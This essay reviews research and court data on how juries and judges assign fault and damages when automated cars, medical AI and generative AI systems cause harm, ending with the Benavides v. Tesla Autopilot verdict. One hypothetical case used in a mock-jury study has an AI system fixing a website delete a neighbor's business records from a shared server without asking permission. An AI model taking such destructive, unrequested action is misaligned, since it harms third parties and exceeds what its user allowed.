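Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, measured how well people's backgrounds and opinions predict their judgment of a specific case. They recruited 1,042 people in Cook County, asked them the kinds of questions lawyers ask prospective jurors, and showed them a two-and-a-half-hour filmed trial. In the film, a plasterer blamed his lung disease on a fireproofing material, while the manufacturer blamed his smoking. The researchers had designed the case to be close, and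 51% of participants favored the plaintiff before any deliberation.

Ten background characteristics, including age, race, income and education, together explained 5.4% of the variation in verdicts. Age alone had no significant effect, although it might well matter more in a case about chatbots. The best single predictor, which explained 6.9% of the variation, was whether people thought that plaintiffs who win damages generally receive too much or too little. A lawyer who knew each person's answer would still have had little idea how most of them would vote.

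Those people had at least watched the same trial. Someone answering DOAR's survey has seen no chat logs, record of the person's earlier illness, or testimony about what the company tested or changed. Nobody has told them what negligence means or that the family has to prove it. They don't have to defend their opinion to jurors who disagree.

Jury selection also changes who serves. The lawyers and the judge question prospective jurors before the trial, and the judge can dismiss anyone who seems unable to be fair. Each side can also remove a limited number without giving a reason. People who say that chatbot companies are always to blame, or never to blame, may therefore not reach the jury.

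Attitudes could still matter to a company that faces hundreds of claims. The low figures in the study by Diamond and colleagues show that opinions do little to distinguish one juror from another. If jurors in general turned against AI companies, the average cost of claims could rise even if each verdict remained hard to predict, and lawyers would account for that in settlements. That shift would reward safety spending only if jurors still distinguished careful companies from careless ones.

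DOAR's questions about safeguards may therefore be more useful to a safety team than its headline figure. More than three-quarters of respondents supported measures such as preventing chatbots from discussing suicide methods, giving users a hotline number, or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers. A plaintiff's lawyer could present any of these as something a reasonable company would have done. Human review is harder to defend on privacy grounds, and Ellen Brickman, who wrote the DOAR report, says many respondents recognized that safeguards are difficult to balance against users' privacy.

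## Experiments on blame when a machine is involved

The Jones Corporation and the chain of snack shops acted only through people. When an AI system harms someone, jurors may also want to blame the system itself, but nobody can sue it and it has no money. They must then assign its share of the fault to the company, the user or the victim. Most experiments on how people divide such blame concern automated cars. Their results depend on whether a person was in charge of the car, which is why they can look contradictory.

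### A taxi with no driver

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who ran the flood experiment with Kamin, later tested judges' reactions to automated cars with Andrew Wistrich, a retired federal magistrate judge. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), they gave short accident cases to 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American. In the first case, a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. The taxi had a human driver in one version and drove itself in the other. In both versions, light flashing off a mirrored building had made the road look clear to the driver or the sensors. The judges read that the company's automated and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

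The judges, who came from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, put an average of 52% of the fault on the taxi company when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove. In those states, a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered something under 67% of the judges' decisions when the automated taxi hit her, and under 51% when the human driver did.

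A second group of judges set damages for pain and suffering after the company had accepted full liability. For the same injury, they awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the gap between the averages came from the extremes. When the taxi drove itself, 6% of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% when a person drove. More than a fifth of the judges named no figure, many because they thought the case lacked detail.

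Rachlinski and Wistrich call this bias, though they concede that the judges may have had reason to assign more fault to the automated taxi. A human driver can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, whereas a software failure may mean that a team of engineers tested the software badly. That reason can't explain the higher awards for an identical injury. The company also had no chance in the experiment to describe its precautions, which it could do at trial.

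Marchant and Bazzi, whom Rachlinski and Wistrich cite among those worried about excessive liability, predicted that juries would go much further, treating the makers of automated cars harshly and imposing large punitive damages. The experiments described here did not ask about punitive damages, so the prediction has to be tested against verdicts such as the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

A far larger experiment in South Korea may show whether ordinary people react as the judges did. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan for 6,200 adults to judge six traffic accidents each. In a pilot, 300 people showed some bias against automated cars when they divided fault, but none when they set damages. Some participants also watch a video explaining that liability encourages companies to invest in safety, but it made no detectable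 difference in the pilot. The researchers had posted no results from the main experiment as of their last update to the registration, in March 2026.

### When a person shares the driving

People tend to blame the human more than the machine when both control the same car. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car with one human and one automated driver. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, participants blamed the machine less than the human when both had made mistakes. A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared accidents caused by a human driver with accidents caused by an automated car, and their participants blamed the automated car more.

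Rachlinski and Wistrich think a high opinion of machines could produce both results. People who expect the software to drive well will fault a human who overrides it or fails to supervise it properly. The same people will be disappointed when the software causes an accident on its own, and judge it more harshly than a human who made the same mistake.

Researchers also get different answers depending on whether they ask about the car or the people behind it. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people about a crash at a busy intersection that injured the other driver. Participants rated how much they blamed the taxi driver or the self-driving car from 0 to 100. At first they blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64 compared with 60). The difference disappeared after they learned five more facts, such as whether the driver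 or car had tried to prevent the crash.

The difference in blame for everyone else was much larger. Participants gave the taxi company a score of 68 when the car drove itself and 35 when a human drove. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 71 and the human driver's instructor 21. Even the injured driver received more blame after a crash with a self-driving car, 26 compared with 21. Participants rated each party separately, so the scores do not have to add up to 100 as a jury's percentages do. Still, a company could face almost twice as much blame for an automated car even though people judge the car itself no more harshly than a human driver.

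Trying to prevent the crash lowered blame for both human drivers and self-driving cars. That is mildly encouraging for a company that invests in safety, but the effort came from the driver or the car, and participants learned nothing about the company's earlier spending on safety.

De Freitas and colleagues found that an automated car's maker can attract blame even when the other vehicle caused the accident. According to PAVE's summary of their work, *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people notice that the automated car's occupant was not in control, imagine that the occupant would have avoided the crash, and conclude that the technology interfered. Participants therefore held the makers of automated cars more liable than the makers or drivers of ordinary cars. People who distrusted automated cars were more likely to respond this way.

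*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, by Avery, examines crashes that follow a handoff, in which the software tells a human to take over, so the person did have control, if only just. Thirty people eligible for jury service each read 16 crash reports, which varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long after the handoff the car crashed. Participants placed the fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and their average answer was 12.5.

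Avery then replaced "the AI" with its developers for a second group of 30 people and with the company that created it for a third. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so participants were not shifting blame from the software to its makers. Many of the reports strongly suggested that the AI or the way it handed over control was the problem.

People perform badly when a machine suddenly gives them control. Avery lists complacency, inattention, loss of skill and too much trust in the machine as the usual reasons. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failing system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A faulty device had caused the autopilot to disconnect, but the pilots received most of the blame.

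In another of Avery's experiments on racially biased bail decisions, participants again faulted the human who had received the decision from a machine. When one human had handed the decision to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. They also put more fault on the party they thought more capable of moral judgment, which may explain why people assign so little fault to machines.

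Avery's groups were small, and the rating scale made participants divide blame between the driver and only one other party. Participants also heard no expert explain why the driver had little chance of reacting well. A plaintiff's lawyer could present that evidence, and Avery reports that teaching people about handoffs may partly correct the bias.

### Four accidents involving generative AI

An AI chatbot or agent usually has a user, who may share the blame with the company and the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November, tested how 199 American mock jurors divide fault in such cases. Each participant judged two of four made-up accidents, in which the victim lost $100,000:

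- Fake kidnapping: A fan of an online influencer used an AI tool and other software to make recordings of her voice begging for rescue. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her.
- Weight-loss plan: A man gave his friend a diet written by an AI system, including its warning that people with kidney disease should see a doctor first. He also recommended fasting. The friend, who had kidney disease, ignored the warning and ended up in the hospital.
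- Leaked manuscript: An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, other users extracted long passages, and the publisher canceled the book deal.
- Data loss: A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted a neighbor's business records from their shared server without asking permission.

In each case, one company had both developed and deployed the system. The researchers wrote the first two cases so that the company had not caused the harm, and the last two so that it had.

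Participants first learned to recognize fault that matters legally. The person or company must have acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind must have been foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
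3. Participants learned how the law turns percentages into payments. They then divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed how much each side would pay.

In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Participants did so in about 40% of judgments about the manuscript, 37% about the deleted data, 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. Those who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely than others to blame the system.

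Some participants treated the AI system almost as an independent wrongdoer. One put 65% of the fault for the lost data on the system and did not blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another assigned the system 35% of the fault, despite reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

### Where the machine's share went

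If an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the law usually adds the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues use the same approach in their first measure of where the AI system's share went. They count any of it that went to the user or victim instead of the company as "blame leakage", after allowing for small differences such as rounding.

Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor who uploaded the novel, and 15% for the AI system. Each then reassigned the system's 15% differently. The last two columns show their answers applied to the $100,000 loss.

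| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Company pays if it owes only its own share | Company pays under joint and several liability if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

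By the first measure, the second participant leaked eight points of blame, two to the author and six to the editor. But that participant may not have meant to spare the company. Removing the AI system leaves 85 points, and dividing each remaining share by 85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, which match the participant's answers. The second measure therefore counts leakage only when the user or victim receives more blame than this scaling would give.

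By both measures, some blame shifted to the system once it could be assigned a share, and the company's share fell to 30%.

Of the 97 judgments that put some fault on the AI system, 71 (73%) showed leakage by the first measure. Blame moved to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. For the second measure, the researchers left out two judgments that had put all the fault on the system, because they contained no other shares to scale up. Of the remaining 95, 26 (27%) showed leakage.

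The 27% is better evidence that people favor the company, since the 73% includes many who kept everyone else's relative blame the same. But the 27% counts only shifts in the company's favor. Other participants gave the company more than its proportional share of the blame, including one who wrote that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". The percentages also cover only the quarter of judgments that had initially blamed the AI system.

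Every participant divided the fault twice, once with the AI system included and once without it. Real jurors never do this, because verdict forms do not list the AI system. The study had no comparison group that considered only the three people and companies from the start, so leakage shows how individuals revised their answers but does not establish that companies received less fault than they would have on an ordinary verdict form. The participants also all had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone, and heard no lawyers.

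### Whether jurors adjust fault to change the payment

Under some legal rules, a small change in a party's share of fault can cause a large change in payment. Depending on the state, a victim may lose the whole award once their own share reaches 1% or 50%, and a company may owe the whole award under joint and several liability once its share reaches 1% or 51%. A juror who knew the rule could help the victim by shifting a few percentage points of fault.

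Nguyen and colleagues taught each of these four rules to some participants before the third phase. A comparison group learned ordinary comparative fault and several liability, which have no such thresholds. Participants moved fault across a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) when they had learned a rule with a threshold, and in only 3 of 131 (2.3%) when they had not.

None of the four rules had a detectable effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6. The few who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover damages, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another assumed, with no support in the case, that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe,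 and raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the exact figure that would make it liable for the whole award.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and helps cause a single, indivisible injury. A victim could then recover full damages from the company even when fault had shifted to a user who couldn't pay. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. They accept that their proposal could slow smaller AI companies, but argue that stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm would justify the change.

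The proposal relies on jurors not inventing fault to make a rich company pay, and the evidence that they won't is fairly weak. For ordinary joint and several liability, the estimated effect was only 0.6 points, but the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7.5. The researchers also did not tell participants whether the user could pay, so participants had less reason to invent fault than jurors who suspect that an injured person will otherwise get nothing. The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, because the victim's share is still deducted from the award.

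### Doctors who overrule the software

Medical AI usually affects patients through the decisions of a trained professional. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked mock jurors about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and then made a decision that injured the patient. Doctors who accepted advice to provide standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care gave doctors no similar protection.

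In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the problem than if the system had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the system was wrong could make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

Doctors who expect this reaction have a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it. That helps patients if the software is right, but it weakens the independent check that the model by De Chiara and colleagues relies on when systems are less accurate. A developer might also gain by making its system raise more alarms. Each alarm a doctor wrongly dismissed would look like the doctor's mistake, while the false alarms would mostly waste the hospital's time.

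### Paying to move the blame

Even a modest shift in blame can change how much a company spends on safety. For the developer whose product could cause a $100 million accident, moderate care costs $1 million and lowers the risk from 4% to 2%. If juries assign the developer a fixed share of the fault however careful it was, and it pays only that share of the damages, moderate care saves it money only when its share is above 50%. The developer would therefore pay for moderate care at the 55% share that one participant gave the company in the manuscript case, but not at the 47% that another gave it.

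A company may also be able to buy a smaller share. Suppose it spends $0.2 million on warnings and on contract terms that require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must check the system's output before acting on it. Suppose also that these measures cut its share of the fault from 55% to 30% but do not change what users actually do. The company's costs, including expected damages, would be:

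| What the company buys | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.2 million |
| Moderate care | $2.1 million |
| Moderate care and the warnings and terms | $1.8 million |
| Only the warnings and terms | $1.4 million |

The company would pay for the warnings and terms and spend nothing on a safer model. Joint and several liability would remove much of the advantage of doing so when users cannot pay.

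Warnings and human checks can also prevent harm. If the AI system in the data-loss case had asked the restaurant owner before deleting files, he might have saved his neighbor's records. Building in that kind of confirmation is a real safety investment. A clause deep in the terms of service that makes the user responsible for checking everything is closer to defensive documentation, particularly if the company knows that hardly any users check. Avery's results suggest that a company can favor a human check for the wrong reason, because a person with little chance of catching an error may still take most of the blame for it.

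None of these experiments varied the warnings or the contract terms, so the size of the shift in the calculation is only an assumption. The weight-loss case came closest, because the AI system had given an explicit warning. In the second phase, one group of participants assigned no fault to the company in 49 of 54 judgments. But the victim's doctor had also testified that the diet was safe, and medical tests indicated that the fasting had caused the damage, so participants had a good reason to clear the company even without the warning.

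Companies seem to face more blame when they remove the human altogether, as with the driverless taxi. This could lead a developer to sell its system as an assistant and keep a person formally in charge, even if the system would be safer working alone. It could also make a developer more careful before releasing a fully independent agent.

The plaintiff's lawyer would try to show that the user had no real chance to prevent the harm. Nguyen and colleagues found that when one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if they had assigned the same percentages at random. In the data-loss case, the company could easily have made its system ask before deleting anything. One participant raised the company's share of fault from 40% to 75%, citing the missing safeguard.

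## What court records show about real juries

Court records cover verdicts that real defendants had to pay or fight, whereas mock jurors know that nobody will pay what they award. The records contain little about the evidence behind each verdict, however. The most representative American records come from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, for which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics and the National Center for State Courts collected data directly from court clerks. The survey covered trials in 1992, 1996, 2001 and, most recently, 2005.

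### How often plaintiffs win

Cohen (2009), in *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, estimates that state courts held 16,397 tort trials in 2005 and that juries decided 90% of them. Plaintiffs won about half of the jury trials, but their chances depended heavily on the type of case. The table leaves out trials that dealt only with damages.

| Type of case | Jury trials | Plaintiff won | Median jury award to winners |
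|---|---|---|---|
| All torts | 13,622 | 51% | $24,000 |
| Car accidents | 7,989 | 64% | $15,000 |
| Dangerous property | 1,678 | 38% | $100,000 |
| Medical malpractice | 2,307 | 23% | $400,000 |
| Asbestos products | 78 | 54% | $721,000 |
| Other defective products | 232 | 21% | $456,000 |

Car accidents dominate the overall figures. Claims about defective products other than asbestos are closer to a suit against an AI developer. Plaintiffs lost about four in five of these, but those who won received a median award 19 times the overall median. Across all civil trials, fewer than one in 20 winning plaintiffs received more than $1 million, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *In 2005, Less Than Five Percent of Plaintiffs Who Won*.

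Courts seldom reduced compensation because a person injured by a product was partly at fault. They did so in only 7% of successful product claims other than asbestos, compared with 41% of successful claims about dangerous property. The product figure comes from only about 50 awards, so it is weak evidence that blaming the user would do little to reduce the damages a developer pays.

### How often juries punish

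In 2005, courts awarded punitive damages in about 3% of the tort trials that plaintiffs won. The median punitive award was $55,000, and 17% of the awards were $1 million or more. Cohen counted only one punitive award among about 100 successful product claims.

That rate is low partly because plaintiffs rarely ask for punitive damages. *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues, 2010) found that plaintiffs sought them in only about 10% of the civil trials they won. They received them in about 30% of the trials where they asked, and in about 60% of those where compensation was at least $1 million.

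Even those rates probably understate jurors' willingness to punish, because Eisenberg and colleagues counted every request for punitive damages in the case file, including those the judge threw out before the jury could consider them. They cite a study of Florida trials from 1989 to 1998, in which juries awarded punitive damages about 90% of the time when judges let them decide. The Florida data came from a commercial verdict reporter, so they may overrepresent large awards.

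*Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) cites a Georgia study in which 3,763 tort suits sought punitive damages and only 15 ended in an award. A company's protection from punitive damages therefore seems to come largely from settlements, failed claims and judges' rulings, rather than from jurors' reluctance to punish.

Product cases follow the same pattern. In the 2010 study's sample, plaintiffs sought punitive damages in 13 of the 122 product liability trials that didn't involve asbestos. They won only one of those 13 trials, and the court awarded no punitive damages in it. Companies may have settled the cases in which their internal documents looked worst.

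### How closely punishment follows compensation

*Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek 2011) compares punitive and compensatory damages in 632 tort and contract trials. The punitive award was no more than three times the compensatory award in 76% of the trials, and more than ten times in 8%. High ratios often came from small losses. The median compensatory award was about $22,000 in trials where the ratio exceeded three to one.

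Eisenberg and colleagues (2006) studied 11,610 trials that plaintiffs won in the first three rounds of the survey, 551 of which ended in punitive damages. The median jury awarded 61 cents in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, and the median judge 60 cents. On a logarithmic scale, differences in compensation explained 58% of the variation in punitive awards. When compensation was ten times larger, the punitive award was typically about seven times larger.

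This can be reconciled with the erratic dollar awards in the mock-jury experiments. Losses in real cases range from a few thousand dollars to many millions, so punitive awards can broadly follow compensation and still differ several-fold between similar cases. Jury awards also varied more than judges' awards, with compensation explaining 50% of the variation for juries and 81% for judges.

The US Supreme Court relied on the median of this distribution in the Exxon Valdez case, when it limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. In *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, Hersch and Viscusi object that a median is a poor upper limit because about half of all awards exceed it, including many that nobody would call excessive.

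### Juries compared with judges

Hersch and Viscusi (2004) concluded from the 1996 survey, in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and awarded more. Eisenberg's group had found no substantial difference in the same data. The two groups disagree mainly about statistical method. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that Hersch and Viscusi's effect was not statistically significant in the one model of whether punitive damages were awarded that accounted for the survey's sampling design. Hersch and Viscusi argue that an extra term in Eisenberg's models, which let the relationship between punitive and compensatory damages differ between judges and juries, could hide a real difference. Eisenberg and colleagues reply that their results did not depend on that term.

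Adding the 2001 data changed the dispute, because it allowed Eisenberg and colleagues to separate physical injuries from other losses:

| Plaintiff's loss | Juries that awarded punitive damages | Judges who awarded punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 102 of 4,591 (2.2%) | 28 of 460 (6.1%) |
| No bodily injury | 170 of 1,464 (11.6%) | 74 of 2,110 (3.5%) |

Overall, juries punished in 4.5% of cases and judges in 4.0%, but there were large differences between them, in opposite directions, for bodily injury and for other losses. The bodily injury result loses statistical significance in the models that control for case type if the researchers leave out a single county, Harris County in Texas. The result for other losses is more robust. An AI developer accused of fraud or defamation might therefore have more to fear from a jury than one accused of causing a physical injury.

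But judges and juries do not hear the same cases. Either side can usually insist on a jury, and plaintiffs demand more money in the cases that juries hear. Juries also hear more tort cases, while judges hear more contract disputes. Juries will look harsher in the records than they are if plaintiffs bring them their best claims for punitive damages, and milder if defendants settle those claims because they fear juries. Hersch and Viscusi report that their findings survived a statistical correction for this sorting, but the correction cannot account for evidence missing from the survey data.

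Hans avoided this problem by asking trial judges for their own view of the same case. Diamond and Salerno report that the few studies comparing liability verdicts have found no tendency for juries to favor plaintiffs more than judges do. Those comparisons don't show whether juries are more likely to make very large awards. Hersch and Viscusi found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95% of them made by juries. But juries decide most high-stakes trials, so the percentage alone doesn't show that judges would have awarded less.

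A company deciding how much to spend on safety also needs to know whether careful defendants do better. Diamond and Salerno describe a study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims in which independent medical experts judged whether an error had harmed the patient. The outcome matched the experts' view in 73% of claims. In another 16%, the patient received nothing despite an error, and in 10% the patient received money when there was no error. Closed claims include settlements as well as verdicts, and avoiding an error is not the same as investing in safety. Still, the study is stronger evidence than a win rate that careful defendants do better, because the experts assessed what the doctors had done.

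### How much defendants actually pay

*Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award* (Hyman, Black and colleagues, 2007) compared verdicts with payments in 306 malpractice cases that plaintiffs won in Texas between 1988 and 2003. With interest, the verdicts came to $482 million in 1988 dollars, but the plaintiffs received $212 million, or 56% less. Plaintiffs with larger verdicts received a smaller share of them. When the verdict was above $2.5 million, the plaintiff received less than the full amount in 98% of cases, and the average reduction was 56%, compared with 8% for verdicts under $100,000.

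Judges' decisions to cut or overturn awards accounted for only about 3% of the gap between what juries awarded and what plaintiffs received, and legal caps on damages for roughly another 30%. Insurance mattered most. In cases with a single payer and a known policy limit, that limit explained at least 73% of the reduction, because plaintiffs usually settled for what the insurer would pay. Doctors paid out of their own pockets in about a dozen cases, and the sums were never large.

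This makes the 56% figure a poor guide for a leading AI developer. An injured patient may accept the limit of a doctor's policy because the doctor has few other assets to collect from, but a developer with billions of dollars in assets can pay far more than its insurance covers. The Texas pattern better fits the start-up that built the medicine app.

Large companies rely more on courts and on bargaining after the verdict. In the 2005 survey, defendants who lost a tort trial asked the trial judge for relief in 18% of cases and received some in 30% of those, so about one loss in 18 led to relief. They filed notices of appeal after about a third of their losses in product cases. Punitive awards face closer review. *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that defends the right to sue, cites a 1992 study in which judges reversed or reduced half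 of the punitive awards in product cases.

Viscusi's *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* examines 64 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Defendants appealed most of them, but reversals were uncommon, and many cases settled without an appeal. The final payment often remains confidential, so nobody can reliably calculate the average reduction for awards of this size.

A large verdict can affect other cases even when the plaintiff collects much less. California Healthline's *Some Large Verdicts in Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Significantly Reduced Through Settlements* describes a $269 million award in Texas that an earlier agreement between the parties reduced to $3 million. An insurers' representative argued that the original figure "sets the bar" for settling similar cases, and a campaigner for limits on lawsuits said that local hospitals had increased their reserves. Hyman and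 colleagues argue that parties should bargain over what a plaintiff can expect to collect. A company would be wise to track both the award and the likely payment, since its opponents will quote the award.

### Counts of "nuclear" verdicts

Insurers and defense lawyers often call a verdict above $10 million "nuclear". Business groups and consultants publish counts of these verdicts, often using commercial verdict reporters, which collect results from lawyers and the news. Eisenberg and colleagues (2006) cite a comparison in which these reporters included, on average, only half of the jury trials in the 2001 court survey and overrepresented plaintiffs' wins and higher awards. A list of large verdicts also leaves out the cases companies won and any later reductions in the awards.

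Because the threshold was fixed, inflation would also have raised the count between 1988 and 2006, even if juries had awarded the same real amounts. By the price index that Hyman and colleagues used, $5.8 million in 1988 was worth as much as $10 million in 2006. To show that juries had become more generous, researchers would need to raise the threshold with inflation and divide the count by the number of trials.

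The inflation-adjusted evidence is mixed:

- Cohen found that the median award in product cases in the 75 largest counties tripled between 1996 and 2005, from $241,000 to $748,000. The number of such trials fell from 421 to 225, so companies may simply have settled more of the smaller cases.
- The median award for all torts in those counties fell from $38,000 to $31,000, a change that could be due to chance.
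- Eisenberg and colleagues found no significant rise in punitive awards between 1992 and 2001.
- Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, reports that McMichael and Viscusi found fewer and smaller punitive awards above $100 million after the *State Farm* ruling in 2003.

For recent years, the evidence comes mainly from groups with a stake in the answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the largest American business lobby, describes a persistent rise in punitive awards and says many stay large after review. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *The Myth of Nuclear Verdicts* (2021) argues, largely from Texas malpractice data, that insurers pay far less than juries award. Verdicts could still have risen even if insurers pay less than the full award, and the court survey ends too early to show whether they did.

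Lawyers who defend companies already expect the trend to reach AI. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a company whose staff debate how heavily to qualify an AI tool's advice and choose clearer answers because customers prefer them. After a disaster, the plaintiff's lawyer presents that debate as a choice to put sales above safety. The example plausibly shows how a large verdict could happen, but not how often one will.

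### Why tried cases are a poor sample

Only about 4% of the tort cases that courts closed in 2005 had gone to trial. The parties choose which cases go to trial, so even a complete record of verdicts would not show how juries would treat an average claim against an AI company.

The plaintiff win rate at trial can stay the same even when juries become much more favorable to plaintiffs. Suppose 100 people sue an AI developer, their claims range evenly in strength from 1 to 100, and juries find for the plaintiff whenever the strength is above 50. The lawyers know this and can judge each claim to within five points, so they settle or drop everything except the claims between 45 and 55, and plaintiffs win about half of the trials. Now suppose juries turn against AI companies and find for the plaintiff whenever the strength is above 20. Only claims between 15 and 25 reach trial, and plaintiffs still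 win about half. But juries would now side with 80 of the 100 plaintiffs instead of 50, and the developer would pay far more in settlements.

Real win rates often differ from 50% because the two sides have different amounts at stake. A company facing thousands of similar claims has a strong reason to settle those it might lose and take to trial those it expects to win. Plaintiffs' 21% success rate in product trials could therefore mean that juries are skeptical of such claims, that companies choose well which cases to take to trial, or both.

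### Estimating ordinary costs and the rare large loss

A developer can best estimate its ordinary costs from its own claims, settlements and legal bills. National win rates and median awards are useful mainly for showing that famous verdicts aren't typical. But a median can't replace an average when a few awards are enormous. In the 2006 study, 58% of juries' punitive awards were under $100,000, so the median was too, but the average was $3.0 million.

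Averages are also unreliable for the largest awards. Del Rossi and Viscusi (2009), in *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, counted 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by the end of 2008, averaging $3.0 billion. One Florida award of $145 billion against tobacco companies, which appeal courts later threw out, accounted for about half the total. Viscusi and McMichael (2014), in *Shifting the Fat-Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, compare the pattern to losses from natural disasters, where extreme events are more common and harder to predict than a bell curve would suggest.

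Suppose a developer pays $20 million a year to settle ordinary claims and faces a small chance of a verdict that would cost it $2 billion after all reductions. If that chance is 1% a year, its total expected cost is $40 million a year. If the chance is 3%, the total is $80 million. The developer could hardly tell from its own history which chance it faced, because the probability of going 20 years without such a verdict is 82% at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one.

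The difference between the two estimates could still determine whether a company invests in safety. A program that costs $25 million a year and halves both risks would save $20 million at the lower estimate and $40 million at the higher one, so the liability savings alone would justify it only at the higher estimate.

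## Recent jury trials of technology companies

The national court survey ended before Autopilot, Instagram or ChatGPT existed. Since August 2025, American juries have ruled against Tesla, Meta and Google over harm that plaintiffs blamed on software. Those trials are the closest guide so far to how jurors would treat an AI developer. In each, the plaintiffs argued some mix of claims that the design was dangerous, that the company misled people about it, and that internal documents showed the company knew of the danger. How much an AI developer spends on safer design, more cautious advertising, or lawyers to vet its documents would depend on which of these arguments persuaded the jurors.

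### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla.

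In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These amounts add up to $42.6 million, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

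The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its system for checking drivers' attention was inadequate, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. They also criticized Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot". Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports their argument that other carmakers chose terms such as "driver assist" so that people would not rely on the technology too much. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot too much and had expected the car to brake. Tesla's lawyer responded that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

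The jurors also heard that Tesla had hidden or lost video and data from the crash, which the plaintiffs later recovered and used to reconstruct the moments before impact. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately withheld the data.

The split of fault suggests that the jurors accepted at least part of the case against the design. Their reason for awarding punitive damages is less clear. Marquette Law School's commentary cites the missing data, earlier Autopilot crashes and Tesla's exaggerated descriptions of what the system could do. Tesla asked for a new trial partly because, it argued, the evidence about the missing data and references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had "led the jury astray". But neither account comes from a juror, and a losing company has an incentive to blame the evidence it wants excluded.

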